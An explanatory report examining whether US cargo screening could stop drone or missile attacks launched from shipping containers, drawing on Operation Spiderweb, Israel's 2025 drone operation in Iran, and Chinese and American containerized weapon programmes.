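# Can cargo screening defend against autonomous drone swarms shipped in containers?

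## What is the threat, and where could inspection meet it?

Customs agencies inspect shipping containers to find smuggled drugs, undeclared goods and weapons. In the United States, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) does this work. It built much of its present system after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the main fear was a nuclear bomb hidden in a container. Armed drones pose a different problem because they can travel as freight, leave the container near a target and fly the rest of the way themselves. Could inspecting containers find these weapons before anyone uses them, and if not, what else protects the targets?

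In June 2025 Ukraine struck air bases deep inside Russia with drones that trucks had carried close to their targets. Several armed forces now build containerized weapons, meaning missile and drone launchers that fit in or look like a standard container. Commentators have since warned of similar attacks in the United States. Small Wars Journal's *Is American Critical Infrastructure Ready for Asymetric Warfare?* (2026) summarises a warning by Michael Wallace of HomelandSecurity Today about a weaponized container on the Mississippi. Wallace is concerned because authorities screen cargo on inland waterways far more loosely than goods entering ports. He adds that most regulated chemical plants lack equipment to detect, track and stop drones, and that the chain of command among the four federal bodies responsible for responding to a swarm is unsettled. The warning is based on events elsewhere,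 and the article offers no case of anyone trying this in the United States.

### The container and the volume of trade

A shipping container is a steel box of standard size, usually 20 or 40 feet long, that ships, trains and trucks can carry without anyone unpacking it. Its doors can stay shut from the factory to the warehouse, which makes it cheap to use but means that an inspector has to make a special effort to find out what is inside. Many companies handle the container along the way, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, warns in *Supply Chain Security* (2026) that every handover is a possible security breach.

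About 12 million containers enter US seaports each year, according to the 2016 Congressional Budget Office (CBO) study *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas*. Newer figures are usually in TEU, which the National Retail Federation defines as one 20-foot container or its equivalent. SGB Media's *NRF Sees Tariff Uncertainty Keeping U.S. Container Imports Below 2025 Levels* put 2025 imports at 25.4 million TEU, citing the federation's port tracker. A 40-foot container counts as two TEU, so that is at least 12.7 million containers, and probably not many millions more, since 40-foot containers dominate ocean trade. Imports in the first nine months of 2026 were 0.8 percent higher than in the same period of 2025, according to figures from the logistics firm Descartes that Global Trade Magazine published in October.

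Twelve million seaborne containers a year is about 33,000 a day, or one every two to three seconds around the clock. CBP's Office of Field Operations, which runs the ports of entry, has nearly 34,000 staff, according to *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation*, its acting head's testimony to a House subcommittee (Sabatino, 2026). That is roughly one seaborne container per employee per day, even if everyone worked every day. The same staff also process land freight and more than a million travellers daily. On a typical day in fiscal year 2024, CBP processed 88,582 truck, rail and sea containers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tariffs, smuggling, and the US-Mexico border wall*.

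Inspecting a container thoroughly takes time because someone has to move it to an examination station, unload it, search the goods and repack them, while the owner pays for storage. One freight company's representative told the Journal of Commerce (2026) that storage and other fees can reach roughly $8,000 to $12,000 when CBP scrutinises export cargo in Southern California. CBP also has two conflicting duties, which GAO (2026) described to Congress as keeping terrorists and their weapons out while helping lawful trade and travel to flow. It therefore has to choose which containers to open, and the defence depends on how well it chooses.

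### Loitering munitions, autonomous weapons and swarms

"Drone swarm" has become a loose name for almost any attack with more than a few drones. Several distinct things sit underneath it.

A loitering munition, such as Israel's Harpy 2, is an armed drone that can wait over an area and then destroys itself when it strikes a target. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The two categories only partly overlap, because a loitering munition's onboard software may pick the target, or a soldier watching a video feed may steer the drone all the way to it.

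Strictly, a swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, while a large group without that coordination is a mass attack. The aerobatic displays that companies put on with more than 3,000 small drones look like swarms, but a central controller directs them, so they don't fit the strict definition. For the people under attack, the distinction may matter less than it sounds, because either kind of attack can cause saturation, meaning that more drones arrive than the defence can engage in the time it has.

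Remotely piloted attack drones and loitering munitions already exist, as do weapons with some capacity to find targets for themselves. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, describes the Turkish Kargu-2, a multicopter the size of a dinner plate that can damage buildings and destroy vehicles (Russell 2022). He cites a 2021 UN report on Libya that said Kargus "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters, and he takes this as autonomous use. It is not entirely clear from the quoted words whether a person chose the targets.

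Forecasts of when autonomous weapons would arrive have been both too early and too late. When Russell was preparing to address a UN meeting in 2015, arms control groups were saying the weapons might arrive in 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". Autonomous weapons of some kind came far sooner than the arms control groups expected, but the tiny, mass-produced kind in the most alarming scenarios was still a projection when Russell wrote in 2022.

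### A million weapons in one box

Shipping containers featured in the debate over autonomous weapons well before 2025, mostly because of Russell. He argues that a small group can launch only a few remotely piloted drones at once because each needs a pilot. Autonomous weapons remove that limit, so the size of an attack depends on how many weapons the attacker can obtain and deliver. If the weapons were also tiny and cheap, a regular container "could hold a million of them", and a handful of people could do as much damage as a weapon of mass destruction.

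Russell calls this a "speculative scenario" in the same passage, but others often leave out that qualification when they repeat the number. Russell explains the assumptions more clearly in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022). The million devices described there are only a few centimetres across and run on special-purpose, low-power chips with the AI built in, whereas the fully autonomous quadcopters feasible at the time were about 50 centimetres wide. Russell has also estimated that a semi-trailer could hold about three million devices, assuming each is an inch across. *Our tiny autonomous killer drone future*, a blog post, quotes that estimate from an article by Sarah Topol.

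A drone ten times as wide takes up about a thousand times the space if its shape stays the same, so at 50 centimetres the million drones would become something like a thousand. Better chips have probably reduced the minimum size since 2022. An attack with a thousand armed drones would still be very serious, but armed forces already plan for attacks on that scale. Causing hundreds of thousands of casualties would require hardware that somebody would first have to design and then manufacture in huge numbers.

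Russell accepts the point about manufacture. He said in Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019) that a working prototype was already within reach and that the barrier was mass production. The same article sketches a scenario in which one in a thousand containers imported from China is full of small drones, which attack federal employees at home on the eve of an invasion of Taiwan. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies military technology, replied there that small drones are vulnerable to jamming, microwaves, nets and bullets, and that a growing threat would draw more money into countermeasures. His remarks in the article do not address the harder problem of stopping thousands of drones that arrive together.

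Inspection looks strongest in the one-in-a-thousand scenario, though the article does not discuss this. CBP takes X-ray or gamma-ray images of about 5 percent of seaborne containers. If it chose them at random and officers recognised every weapon they saw, the chance of missing all of a hundred armed containers would be about 1 in 170, compared with 95 percent for a single armed container. CBP does not choose at random, and recognition is far from certain, so these figures are not forecasts. Still, a vast plot through the ports would probably be hard to hide, while a single armed container would be harder for inspectors to catch.

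Russell wants a treaty, rules that require drone makers to know their customers, and intelligence work to spot anyone who is accumulating components or setting up an assembly line. He does not propose stopping the weapons at the port, and he mentions the container mainly to show how compact such an arsenal could be.

### Screening, scanning, imaging and physical examination

The word "inspected" has confused public debate about containers for more than twenty years. During the 2004 presidential campaign, Senator John Kerry said repeatedly that 95 percent of the containers entering US ports went uninspected. CBP called this a myth and said it used intelligence to review information on 100 percent of cargo, as FreightWaves' *CBP says it reviews data on all incoming containers* reported. Both claims could be right, because CBP's figure referred to reviews of paperwork and data, which can be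 done without looking inside a container.

Four terms keep the matter straight. Imagine a container whose papers declare garden furniture.

- Screening means judging the container's risk from documents, data and intelligence, without looking inside. An officer checks who is sending the furniture, to whom and by what route, and notices, say, that the importer has never dealt in furniture before.
- Scanning means passing the container through a machine, which may be either a radiation detector or an X-ray or gamma-ray imager. A truck drives the furniture past a radiation detector on its way out of the port, and the alarm stays silent.
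- Imaging is the kind of scanning that produces a picture of the contents. An officer looks at an X-ray of the box and asks whether the shapes could be stacked chairs.
- Physical examination means opening the doors and inspecting the goods by hand. Staff take the chairs out and look at what is behind them.

A high-risk container is one that screening has marked for imaging or examination. Screening comes first and covers all cargo. CBP must receive cargo data 24 hours before a container is loaded at the foreign port, according to GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025). Coast Guard personnel at CBP's National Targeting Center told GAO that they often find that a ship is carrying containers not listed on any manifest, and that they alert the port because they do not know what is inside.

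CBP officials can truthfully say that the agency scans every container entering by sea or land, because it scans them all for radiation. Radiation detectors find nuclear and radiological material, so they would not detect a drone with a conventional explosive, which contains neither. An officer can see such a weapon only through imaging or physical examination.

Sabatino testified that CBP used its large inspection systems on more than 17 million "sea containers, rail cars, and vehicles" in fiscal year 2025. That total combines several kinds of traffic, much of it at land borders, and does not give the share for containers arriving by ship. Although it is larger than the yearly number of seaborne containers, it does not show that CBP now images every one.

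### Three routes to a target

Drones could reach a target in the United States, or any other trading country, in three broad ways, and container inspection is much more relevant to some of them than to others.

The first is the cargo route. The weapon enters as freight, with papers that describe it as something else, and goes off after a truck or train has carried it inland. Customs inspection exists for this case. Officials have a chance to stop the container at the foreign port before loading, and another when it arrives. But CBO pointed out, in discussing nuclear weapons, that a weapon inspected on arrival has already reached a US port. If the target is the harbour or a naval base beside it, that inspection may come too late, and only a check overseas would help. Freight that crosses from Canada or Mexico by truck or rail also belongs to this route, though it reaches CBP at a land crossing.

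The second is the ship route, in which the weapon fires from the deck or hold before the vessel unloads, so inspectors at the destination port never examine it. Inspection at the port of loading could in principle help if that port's government cooperates and the ship's operator is innocent, but it would not help against a state that arms its own vessel. The Coast Guard requires 96 hours' notice before a ship enters the country and can board vessels that concern it. These checks cover the ship and its crew, take place at sea or at the dock, and rely on different powers from a customs examination.

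In the third route, the inside route, the attacker buys or assembles the drones in the target's country. Russell's warning about civilian products applies here because camera drones and their parts are ordinary merchandise. Some will have come through a port in a container. Even if CBP opened the container, the officer would have found a lawful import that matched its papers and would have been right to release it.

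Port inspection can therefore address only the cargo route, and even there, a weapon aimed at the port itself has to be found before it sails.

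## What did the attacks of June 2025 show?

Most of the recent warnings about drones in containers stem from two operations. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases in Operation Spiderweb, using drones that had crossed Russia on trucks. On June 13, Israel opened its campaign against Iran, partly with drones that its agents had smuggled into the country. Ukraine has described its operation at length, and journalists and satellite analysts have checked parts of its account. Much less is public about Israel's operation.

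### Operation Spiderweb

The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) spent about a year and a half preparing the attack. In the SBU's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*, Vasyl Maliuk, then its head, described a front company that agents set up in Chelyabinsk, near the Ural Mountains. They rented offices and warehouses close to the local branch of the FSB, the Russian security service responsible for catching foreign agents. The company bought five trucks and hired Russian drivers. Maliuk said the agents had left Russia by the time the drivers set out for the airfields.

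The drivers thought they were delivering prefabricated houses. *Caught in the web* (Mediazona, 2025), which draws on interviews with their families and friends, reports that one driver, Mikhail Ryumin, was dozing in his parked cab near Ivanovo when a bang woke him and he saw drones leaving his trailer. He phoned his wife, who told him to call the police. FSB officers detained him at the scene.

Drones from four trucks attacked four bases: Olenya in the far north, Ivanovo and Dyagilevo in central Russia, and Belaya in Siberia, which is 4,500 kilometres from Ukraine according to The Moscow Times (2025). A fifth truck, heading for the Ukrainka base in the Far East, caught fire on the highway, and an explosion killed its driver, Vasily Pytikov.

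The usual figure of 117 drones comes from Ukrainian officials, and the Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025* gives it as the number that attacked the four airfields. Maliuk has also spoken of delivering 150. Both figures could be right if 117 drones took off and the other 33, about one truckload, were in the truck that burned, though this is only an inference from the numbers.

### Why the damage counts differ

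Ukraine's official total is 41 aircraft "destroyed", at a cost to Russia of more than $7 billion. Other Ukrainian statements make a weaker claim about the same 41. Maliuk, for example, said the strike damaged them, according to Vialko's *Operation Spiderweb*. A senior NATO official said 40 aircraft were damaged, but counted only 10 to 13 of those as destroyed, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025). Much of the apparent dispute is therefore about how badly the aircraft were damaged.

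Janes, a defence intelligence company, published the most careful independent count in *Operation Spiderweb* (2025). Its analysts matched the attack videos to individual aircraft in satellite images from before and after. They concluded that the drones destroyed 12 aircraft (seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and an An-12 transport), damaged two and possibly damaged eight more. Khomenko's *Ukraine’s Drones Wipe Out 13 Russian Warplanes in Deep Strikes* reports a satellite-based count of at least 13 destroyed. US intelligence estimated that the attacks put 20 aircraft out of commission, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *The investigation has been completed*.

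| Who counted | Aircraft hit or damaged | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| SBU | 41 | 41 in one statement, no separate figure in others |
| NATO official, in Novaya Gazeta Europe | 40 | 10 to 13 |
| US intelligence, in Komersant Ukrainian | 20 | No figure |
| Janes | 14, and possibly 8 more | 12 |
| Russian defence ministry, in Mediazona | "Several" caught fire | No figure |

Satellite images show burned-out bombers more clearly than punctured ones. The Moscow Times noted that images of one base showed scorched grass and no obvious damage to aircraft, but shrapnel damage would be harder to see. The SBU's videos, by contrast, can overstate the damage. They show strikes on more bombers than satellite images had confirmed, and The Insider points out that in the footage of an A-50 radar plane it is unclear whether the drones exploded or only started fires.

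Russia's defence ministry said "several units of aviation equipment" caught fire in the Murmansk and Irkutsk regions and that its forces repelled the attacks in the other three regions. Russian investigators later put the damage at 2 billion rubles, roughly $24 million at the exchange rate Mediazona uses, which is about a three-hundredth of Ukraine's figure. The head of the FSB, Alexander Bortnikov, dismissed reports of "alleged enormous damage" as British propaganda, according to RBC-Ukraine. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU dismisses Russian 'Spiderweb' operation claims as cover for battlefield failures* (2025), the SBU called such statements Russia's attempt to justify its own failure.

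The two sides' evidence agrees on where the damage occurred. All 12 aircraft on the Janes list were at Olenya and Belaya, the two bases where Russia admitted fires. Analysts could not confirm that the drones destroyed anything at Dyagilevo or Ivanovo, but this doesn't show that defenders stopped them. Across the operation, Ukraine used about ten drones for each aircraft it certainly destroyed.

### Wooden cabins, not shipping containers

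Some accounts say the drones took off from shipping containers. Africk's *How the U.S. can defend against attacks like Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb* refers to "shipping containers on the back of trucks", and others say these were standard 40-foot containers. The people closest to the operation describe small cabins instead. Maliuk called them small houses and hunting cabins. Ryumin's wife saw the "little house" that he was to transport, and a colleague of Pytikov's said that truckers call such loads "cabins". Janes describes purpose-built wooden containers, which may have started the confusion because "container" can mean any box.

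The drones were carried in cabins, and no public account describes any of them passing through a seaport in a steel shipping container. Mistaking the cabins for shipping containers makes Spiderweb look like a failure of container inspection.

### Pilots with software as a backup

*The Next Pearl Harbor* (Walker, 2025) describes "117 drones piloted by artificial intelligence". In Ukrainian accounts, people played a much larger part. These were first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Maliuk said the best operators of an SBU special unit gathered at a control point on the day and carried out the plan. An SBU source told UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, that the technology allowed real-time control from thousands of kilometres away. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said each drone had its own pilot.

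According to an SBU statement quoted by Janes, some drones lost their signal and "switched to performing a mission using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route". The warhead then went off on contact with "a specifically designated target". Janes thinks operators probably took manual control near the bases to guide the drones to particular aircraft. hromadske's *Ukraine's SBU releases drone footage of Spiderweb strikes on Russian strategic aircraft* also describes a mixture of automatic flight and manual control.

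On this evidence, people chose the targets, and software kept a drone on its mission when it lost contact. An autonomous weapon in the strict sense selects its own targets, so this falls short of one. The backup mode came closer, but how close depends on whether a drone without a signal flew to a fixed spot or recognised an aircraft on its own. The SBU referred to "some drones", so it is also unclear how often the backup mode mattered. These accounts don't describe drones coordinating with one another, so Spiderweb was a mass attack rather than a swarm.

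Russell argues that the number of pilots limits a remotely piloted attack. If Zelenskyy is right, Spiderweb needed about a hundred. Ukraine, in the fourth year of a drone war, had that many to spare, but a small group probably would not. The operation is good evidence of what an intelligence service can do with piloted drones, but weak evidence that a handful of people could release thousands of weapons that need no pilots.

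### Where someone could have stopped it

Customs officers at the Russian border had the first chance to detect the equipment. Africk writes that covert operatives assembled the drones inside Russia, and Janes reports the same of the wooden containers. Maliuk's remark that it was hard to get "these houses" into Russia suggests that some of the larger equipment also crossed the border. The accounts are not fully consistent, but they make it unlikely that any officer encountered a complete cabin loaded with armed drones.

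A customs inspector could have come across components. Many of these were ordinary goods that would raise little suspicion on an X-ray, although some fell under sanctions, which gave customs a separate reason to stop them. Explosives would have been suspicious, because a dealer in wooden houses has no legitimate reason to import them. Mediazona cites a report in the Economist that about 300 explosive devices entered Russia along with the drones.

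But Maliuk has said that the SBU, among other methods, bribed Russian customs officials to get sanctioned goods into Russia. If so, officials knowingly let at least part of the shipment through, and better equipment would not have helped. His brief public remarks do not make clear whether the bribes also covered the explosives.

Once across the border, the cargo was domestic freight. Ryumin's trip from Chelyabinsk to the Ivanovo region was about a thousand miles, and his wife recalled that the travel documents were in order. Pytikov's colleague, who had hauled similar loads for almost eight years, said that such cabins come sealed and that no driver would take the walls apart. Ryumin's and Pytikov's trucks both broke down and stood idle for a time with the weapons on board. A police officer who stopped to look would have needed a reason to break open a sealed cabin whose papers were in order.

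The freight company may have been the better clue. Its owner had opened the business only in October 2024 and acquired the trucks that December. Customs screening is meant to flag new companies like this one, but no one in Russia or the United States routinely screens a truckload of houses moving within the country.

### Israel's drones in Iran

Israel's attack on June 13, which it called Operation Rising Lion, combined air strikes with weapons already inside Iran. Walker, drawing on Israeli media, writes that agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, deployed quadcopters and other loitering munitions "from trucks smuggled into the country" and from a hidden drone base near Tehran. These weapons attacked air defences and opened the way for 200 Israeli jets. RealClearWire's *The Spiderweb and the Lion* (2025), by the retired naval intelligence officer Andy Thaxton, adds that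 the operation killed Revolutionary Guards commanders and at least one senior nuclear scientist, but does not separate the effects of the smuggled weapons from those of the jets.

Both accounts are second-hand, and Mossad benefits from being thought able to reach anywhere. Neither gives the number of drones or explains how people controlled them, so the drones' degree of autonomy is unknown.

If the phrase about smuggled trucks is literally true, vehicles carrying weapons crossed Iran's border, and its guards may have had a better chance to find weapons than Russia's did. But the trucks may equally have crossed where there was no checkpoint. Finding the base near Tehran, like finding the Chelyabinsk warehouse, was a job for counterintelligence. Iran was expecting an Israeli attack and had strong reason to search for Israeli agents, but it still failed to detect the operation.

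### Russia's response and the plots since

Russia moved many of its surviving bombers to more remote bases, farther from Ukraine, but Belaya was already remote and the drones reached it by road. Aircraft shelters, another defence at the target, would help wherever the attack starts.

The criminal case reached only the drivers. Investigators compiled a case file of about 90 volumes and charged four men with terrorism, but the alleged organiser had fled and other suspects remained unidentified. In September 2026 the Moscow City Court released the drivers after more than fifteen months in detention, because prosecutors had refused to approve the indictment and conceded that the evidence was insufficient. Mediazona's *Free but not quite yet* (2026) reports that the case remains open and that the men must stay in Moscow.

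The FSB says it has foiled several similar attacks since Spiderweb. On July 13, 2026, it announced that it had stopped plans to strike the Shagol air base in the Chelyabinsk region and the Ukrainka air base, which Spiderweb had failed to reach. Officers seized 24 armed drones with neural-network control modules, according to *ФСБ показала склад дронов, которые планировали использовать агенты Киева* (Белаш, 2026), a Russian state television report. Such a module might do anything from holding a course to choosing a target, so this description doesn't establish that the drones were autonomous weapons.

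The FSB says that larger drones and balloons carried these drones over the border into Russia, as Век's *ФСБ раскрыла схему доставки дронов под видом бытовой техники* (2026) reported. That route bypassed customs. Officers followed the suspects across the country and arrested them once they had finished assembling the weapons, according to *Рой наводили шведы* (2026) in the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета.

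A day later the FSB announced another case, involving 35 drones in a warehouse near a strategic enterprise in the Moscow region. Xinhua's *Russia thwarts planned drone attack on strategic facility near Moscow* (2026) reports that intelligence led officers to the warehouse, and that they destroyed all the drones, detained one suspect and killed another.

This second case is the most relevant to cargo inspection. The Russian weekly Аргументы Недели reported in *Украинцы пытались провезти в РФ дроны под видом испанской плитки* (2026) that the drones travelled as freight through Slovakia, Poland and Belarus. That route crosses the customs border between Poland and Belarus. If the account is accurate, the drones crossed it as cargo, and an intelligence operation found them later, beside the target.

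All of this comes from the FSB or from Russian media repeating it. The Moscow Times' *FSB Claims It Foiled Ukrainian Attacks on Military Air Bases* (2026) rightly presents the air-base plots as a claim. The agency had an embarrassing failure to make up for, and it would have no reason to advertise plots it missed. Even in its own flattering account, it credits these successes to informers and surveillance, not to truck checks or cargo scanners.

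The evidence from elsewhere in Europe is more mixed. In early August 2026 someone found a drone carrying explosives near a Ukrainian cargo aircraft at Leipzig airport in Germany, and a plane collided with another drone in mid-air. *CIA warned Europe of Russian drone attack from vessels* (Höller, 2026) reports that German authorities attributed the attack to Russia after a month's investigation. Höller doesn't explain how the drones got to Leipzig, so it is hard to say whether inspecting freight could have helped. He also relays a report in the Spanish newspaper El Mundo that the CIA had warned of a Russian plan to launch drones hidden in containers on commercial ships in the Mediterranean. The El Mundo report rests on one anonymous Lithuanian intelligence source, and nobody has independently corroborated it.

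### Could it happen through an American port?

Within weeks of the attacks, Walker, a US Navy officer, argued that warships in port are as exposed as the Russian bombers were, and that an adversary could hide drones in containers on a merchant ship bound for a harbour near a naval base. EurAsian Times' *Chinese Web Around U.S. Military Bases Worries Americans* reports similar fears about Chinese state-owned cargo ships. These ships also pose a separate problem, because a weapon could be fired from the ship itself.

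Part of the comparison between Russian and American bases holds up well. Trucks pass American bases all day, and guards have no more reason to suspect one than Russian police had to suspect a load of cabins. An attacker could use an honest driver with papers that look genuine in Florida as easily as in Ivanovo. Spiderweb also worked even though one truck in five never arrived, so a defence that catches an occasional shipment may reduce such an attack without preventing it.

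The analogy with a container attack is weakest at the port. Ukraine brought in what it needed, partly by corrupting officials, and assembled the weapon afterwards instead of sending it through customs complete. An attacker who shipped complete, armed drones to an American port would give inspectors a much better chance than Russian customs had, because the explosives and the aircraft would be in the same container. The Moscow region case may show that such a shipment can still get through, but it is a single unverified account and involves a land route.

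Ukraine also had advantages that would be hard to reproduce. It was already at war with Russia, so if the drones had been discovered, it would have lost the operation and perhaps its agents, but the discovery could not have started a war. If armed Chinese drones were discovered in an American port in peacetime, that might start one. EurAsian Times also says a Chinese attack is unlikely unless the two countries are already fighting. A terrorist group would worry less about escalation, but it would lack the trained pilots, agents in the country and eighteen months of state support that the SBU had.

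Thaxton's version of the warning is closer to what happened. He worries about an enemy who settles in the target country and prepares patiently, and he wants more counterintelligence, tighter review of foreign land purchases near bases, and more inspection of Chinese-flagged ships. The FSB's account of 2026 supports the call for more counterintelligence. Land reviews would not have exposed Spiderweb, because its agents rented their warehouses, and the one used for the Ivanovo attack was about a thousand miles from the target. Ship inspections would not have exposed it either, because it involved no ships.

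The nearest American equivalent of Spiderweb would therefore begin with a small freight company in a rented warehouse. CBP might have handled some of the parts as lawful imports, but it would have no routine reason to see the finished load. The people who might notice the preparations would be landlords, explosives suppliers, local police and the FBI.

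## What if the weapon is fired from the ship?

A ship can bring a weapon within range of a coast without unloading anything. The attacker then needs no warehouse, truck or unsuspecting driver, and customs officers never get to inspect the container. At least five countries have built, tested or advertised launchers that fit in a shipping container. Most of these launchers are for missiles, and drones were added later. Some are much further along than others, and a launcher shown in a sales video is much less cause for alarm than a fleet of armed freighters.

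### Missiles in boxes since 2010

The best-known containerized missile is Russia's Club-K. The Washington Times (2025) reports that US intelligence first learned of it around 2010 from a marketing video. The launcher sits inside what looks like an ordinary container and fires either an anti-ship missile or the Kalibr, a cruise missile for targets on land. The Russian company behind it advertised that "almost every type of ship can be turned into a missile ship", but the newspaper names no buyer and no merchant ship that has carried it.

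By the same article's calculation, a freighter 1,000 miles out in the Atlantic could use Club-K to hit any city from Boston to Miami and targets as far inland as Chicago. This assumes the missile has the range of the Russian navy's own Kalibr, 930 to 1,550 miles. The version Russia offers for export flies only about 300 kilometres (190 miles), so the calculation holds if Russia arms the freighter itself but not if another government or a militia buys the system.

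Israel and Iran have both test-fired ballistic missiles from merchant ships. Israel Aerospace Industries launched its LORA missile from one ship in 2017 and from another in 2020. The 2017 shot came from a truck parked on the deck, though the company also offers LORA in a container. In 2024 Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired a short-range missile from the Shahid Mahdavi, a merchant ship they had converted for naval use.

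The US Navy has tested a container launcher too. Lockheed Martin's Mk 70 has four launch cells, each long enough for a Tomahawk cruise missile. According to Naval News' *Container Ship Turned Missile Battery Spotted in China*, the warship USS Savannah used a containerized launcher to fire an SM-6 missile at a target in the eastern Pacific. In March 2026 the Navy's top officer, Admiral Daryl Caudle, started a wider programme to put missiles, radars, submarine-hunting sensors and drone swarms into containers. "I want to containerize everything," he said, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Navy plans to operate more than 30 medium-sized drone ships in the Indo-Pacific, each with deck space for two 40-foot containers.

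American officials worry most about China. The Pentagon wrote in its 2024 report on Chinese military power that China was developing a container launcher "for covert employment of the YJ-18 aboard merchant ships". The YJ-18 is a cruise missile that can strike ships and targets on land. A Chinese container launcher had already appeared at the 2022 Zhuhai air show. It is unclear how far the work has progressed. The Washington Times reports that US intelligence agencies believed the missile was in flight testing in 2019, but that outsiders don't know whether China has fired the container version. Both could be true if the tests used an ordinary launcher. Vermilion China's *China's Container-launched Cruise Missiles* also describes mass production only as a possibility.

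A navy may want containers for practical reasons, since a crane can swap a radar for a missile launcher in a day and any ship with deck space can carry either. The American programme rests largely on that convenience. With the word "covert", however, the Pentagon is accusing China of planning to hide the weapon on a ship that looks civilian. It published that conclusion without the intelligence behind it.

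None of these accounts describes anyone firing a containerized missile from a merchant ship in combat.

### The strange case of the Zhong Da 79

On Christmas Day 2025, photographs of a small Chinese container ship covered in weapons began circulating on the Chinese internet. Rogoway (2025), in *Chinese Cargo Ship Packed Full Of Modular Missile Launchers Emerges*, counted 15 containers with four large launch tubes each, for a total of 60 cells, two-thirds as many as an older American destroyer carries. Naval News located the ship, the Zhong Da 79, in satellite images of Shanghai and counted at least 48 cells. The counts differ over whether each row held four containers or five. The deck also carried a large rotating radar, decoy launchers and a rapid-fire gun for shooting down incoming missiles.

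A week later, workers had removed all but 24 of the 60 missile cells and used the space for a catapult made of four trucks locked together nose to tail, with a stealthy combat drone on top. The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Container Ship Gets Mobile Launch Track for Drone Fighters* (2026) puts the track's length at only 120 to 150 feet. The ship cannot land the drones afterwards. Rogoway (2026), in *Chinese Cargo Ship Converted To Launch Advanced Combat Drones Emerges (Updated)*, doubted whether such a catapult would work on a rolling deck in salt air and thought the drones might be mock-ups.

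Videos from January 2026 show the ship under way with its weapons aboard, according to Defensemirror.com's *Chinese Combat Container Ship Revealed* (2026). UNITED24 Media relayed a description of this as initial sea trials and noted that nobody had reported a live firing. At the end of June, the Beijing Institute of Technology posted a video of three of the catapult trucks lined up on what looks like a runway, launching a propeller-driven drone. *Could China's containerised aircraft launcher reshape rules of modern warfare?* (Liu, 2026) reports that the video also showed crews loading the equipment onto the Zhong Da 79, and that the post later disappeared.

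The ship sails, and a shorter version of the catapult can launch a light drone on land. Nobody has publicly shown a missile leaving the ship, a drone leaving it at sea, or a combat system that connects the radar to the missiles. Rogoway suspected that China staged at least part of the display for foreign viewers, and the containers are labelled as a development kit. This is most likely a serious development project, partly staged for show, and there isn't enough evidence to call the ship an operational warship.

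The ship is also a poor example of a hidden weapon. Its radar stands on top of three stacked containers and its gun is in plain view, so a boarding officer would not need an X-ray to find them, although Asia Times describes a Chinese experiment with "concealed firepower". The layout makes more sense as a cheap substitute for a frigate in a war over Taiwan, where the ship could help protect an invasion fleet from aircraft.

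The Maritime Executive's *China Has Turned a Small Container Feeder Into an Arsenal Ship* takes roughly this view. The Zhong Da 79 is slow, lacks a warship's protection against damage and would be vulnerable without an escort, but China could convert many more ships. Nearly 8,000 vessels fly the flag of China or Hong Kong, and Chinese owners have another 4,400 under other flags. Converted ships could hide among ordinary traffic, which is more worrying than anything the Zhong Da 79 has done so far.

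China's newest design is not disguised as a civilian ship. A model shown at the Zhuhai air show in December 2026 revealed the layout of an uncrewed warship with bays for containerized weapons, including one container with dozens of small cells that are probably for drones. *China’s Mysterious Trimaran Is An Ultra-Modular Uncrewed Arsenal Ship* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that a vessel of this type, about 180 feet long, is already in the water, although it may be only a demonstrator.

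### The Pentagon's own drone containers

The United States also wants containers full of drones. In February 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a container that could launch and recover drones without an operator for each one. In April the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, asked for a container that could launch, land, recharge and relaunch up to 500 drones for several days with nobody present (Trevithick, 2026, *Drone Swarms Packed Into Unassuming Containers Sought By DARPA*). The drones should work together without satellite navigation, which would make them a swarm in the strict sense.

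DARPA issued a request for information, an early step in which an agency asks what industry could build without committing to buy anything. DARPA is asking because, according to the notice, existing drones of this size usually need people to recover, refuel and relaunch them. The closest civilian product is a container from the Chinese company DAMODA that can launch, land and recharge thousands of small drones, but these fly scripted light shows near the container.

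Trevithick points out that a military container like this could be placed deep in enemy territory, and compares it with Spiderweb and Israel's drones in Iran. Hiding the container there is Trevithick's idea; the quoted parts of the notice ask for compatibility with standard military containers and transport, and do not mention secrecy. Still, American officials warn about Chinese container launchers while their own government is trying to buy the same type of weapon. It would therefore be hard to persuade either Washington or Beijing to accept a ban on containerized weapons.

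### Before the ship docks

Even if CBP imaged every container that arrived, that would not stop an attack from the ship, because the weapon would be fired before anyone unloaded it. CBP also screens cargo before the ship sails, but much of the data comes from the carrier, which in the worst case is working for the attacker.

The controls that matter here apply to the ship. The Coast Guard must receive a notice of arrival 96 hours ahead. The notice gives the ship's name and flag, its last five foreign ports, a general description of the cargo and details of any explosives or other dangerous goods. CBP receives a list of everyone on board. Two Coast Guard intelligence centres, in Virginia and California, check arriving ships and track others around the world.

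Four days' notice is a useful margin against missiles. A container ship making 18 knots covers about 1,700 nautical miles in 96 hours. Defensemirror.com gives the range of one version of the YJ-18 as about 540 kilometres, which such a ship would reach roughly 16 hours before docking. The Coast Guard would therefore have about 80 hours to decide that something was wrong and stop the ship before its destination came within range. Small drones would have to launch much closer, leaving even more time. But the ship's own side fills in the notice, and a ship bound for another country does not have to send one.

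If a vessel looks suspicious, armed Coast Guard teams can board it offshore or in port, question the crew and search for contraband. They can also escort a high-risk ship or keep other traffic away from it. The Coast Guard keeps its method for choosing ships classified. CBP officials told GAO that their officers board every vessel arriving from a foreign port, but CBP takes the lead at the dock, when the ship is already beside one of the most likely targets. The officers mainly look for stowaways and contraband, and search cargo on board only if they see a need. A large ship carries thousands of containers, stacked so tightly that nobody can open most of them until a crane has moved the others.

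Staffing also limits boardings. Coast Guard officials at one port told GAO that they relied on help from CBP and other agencies because they were short of people.
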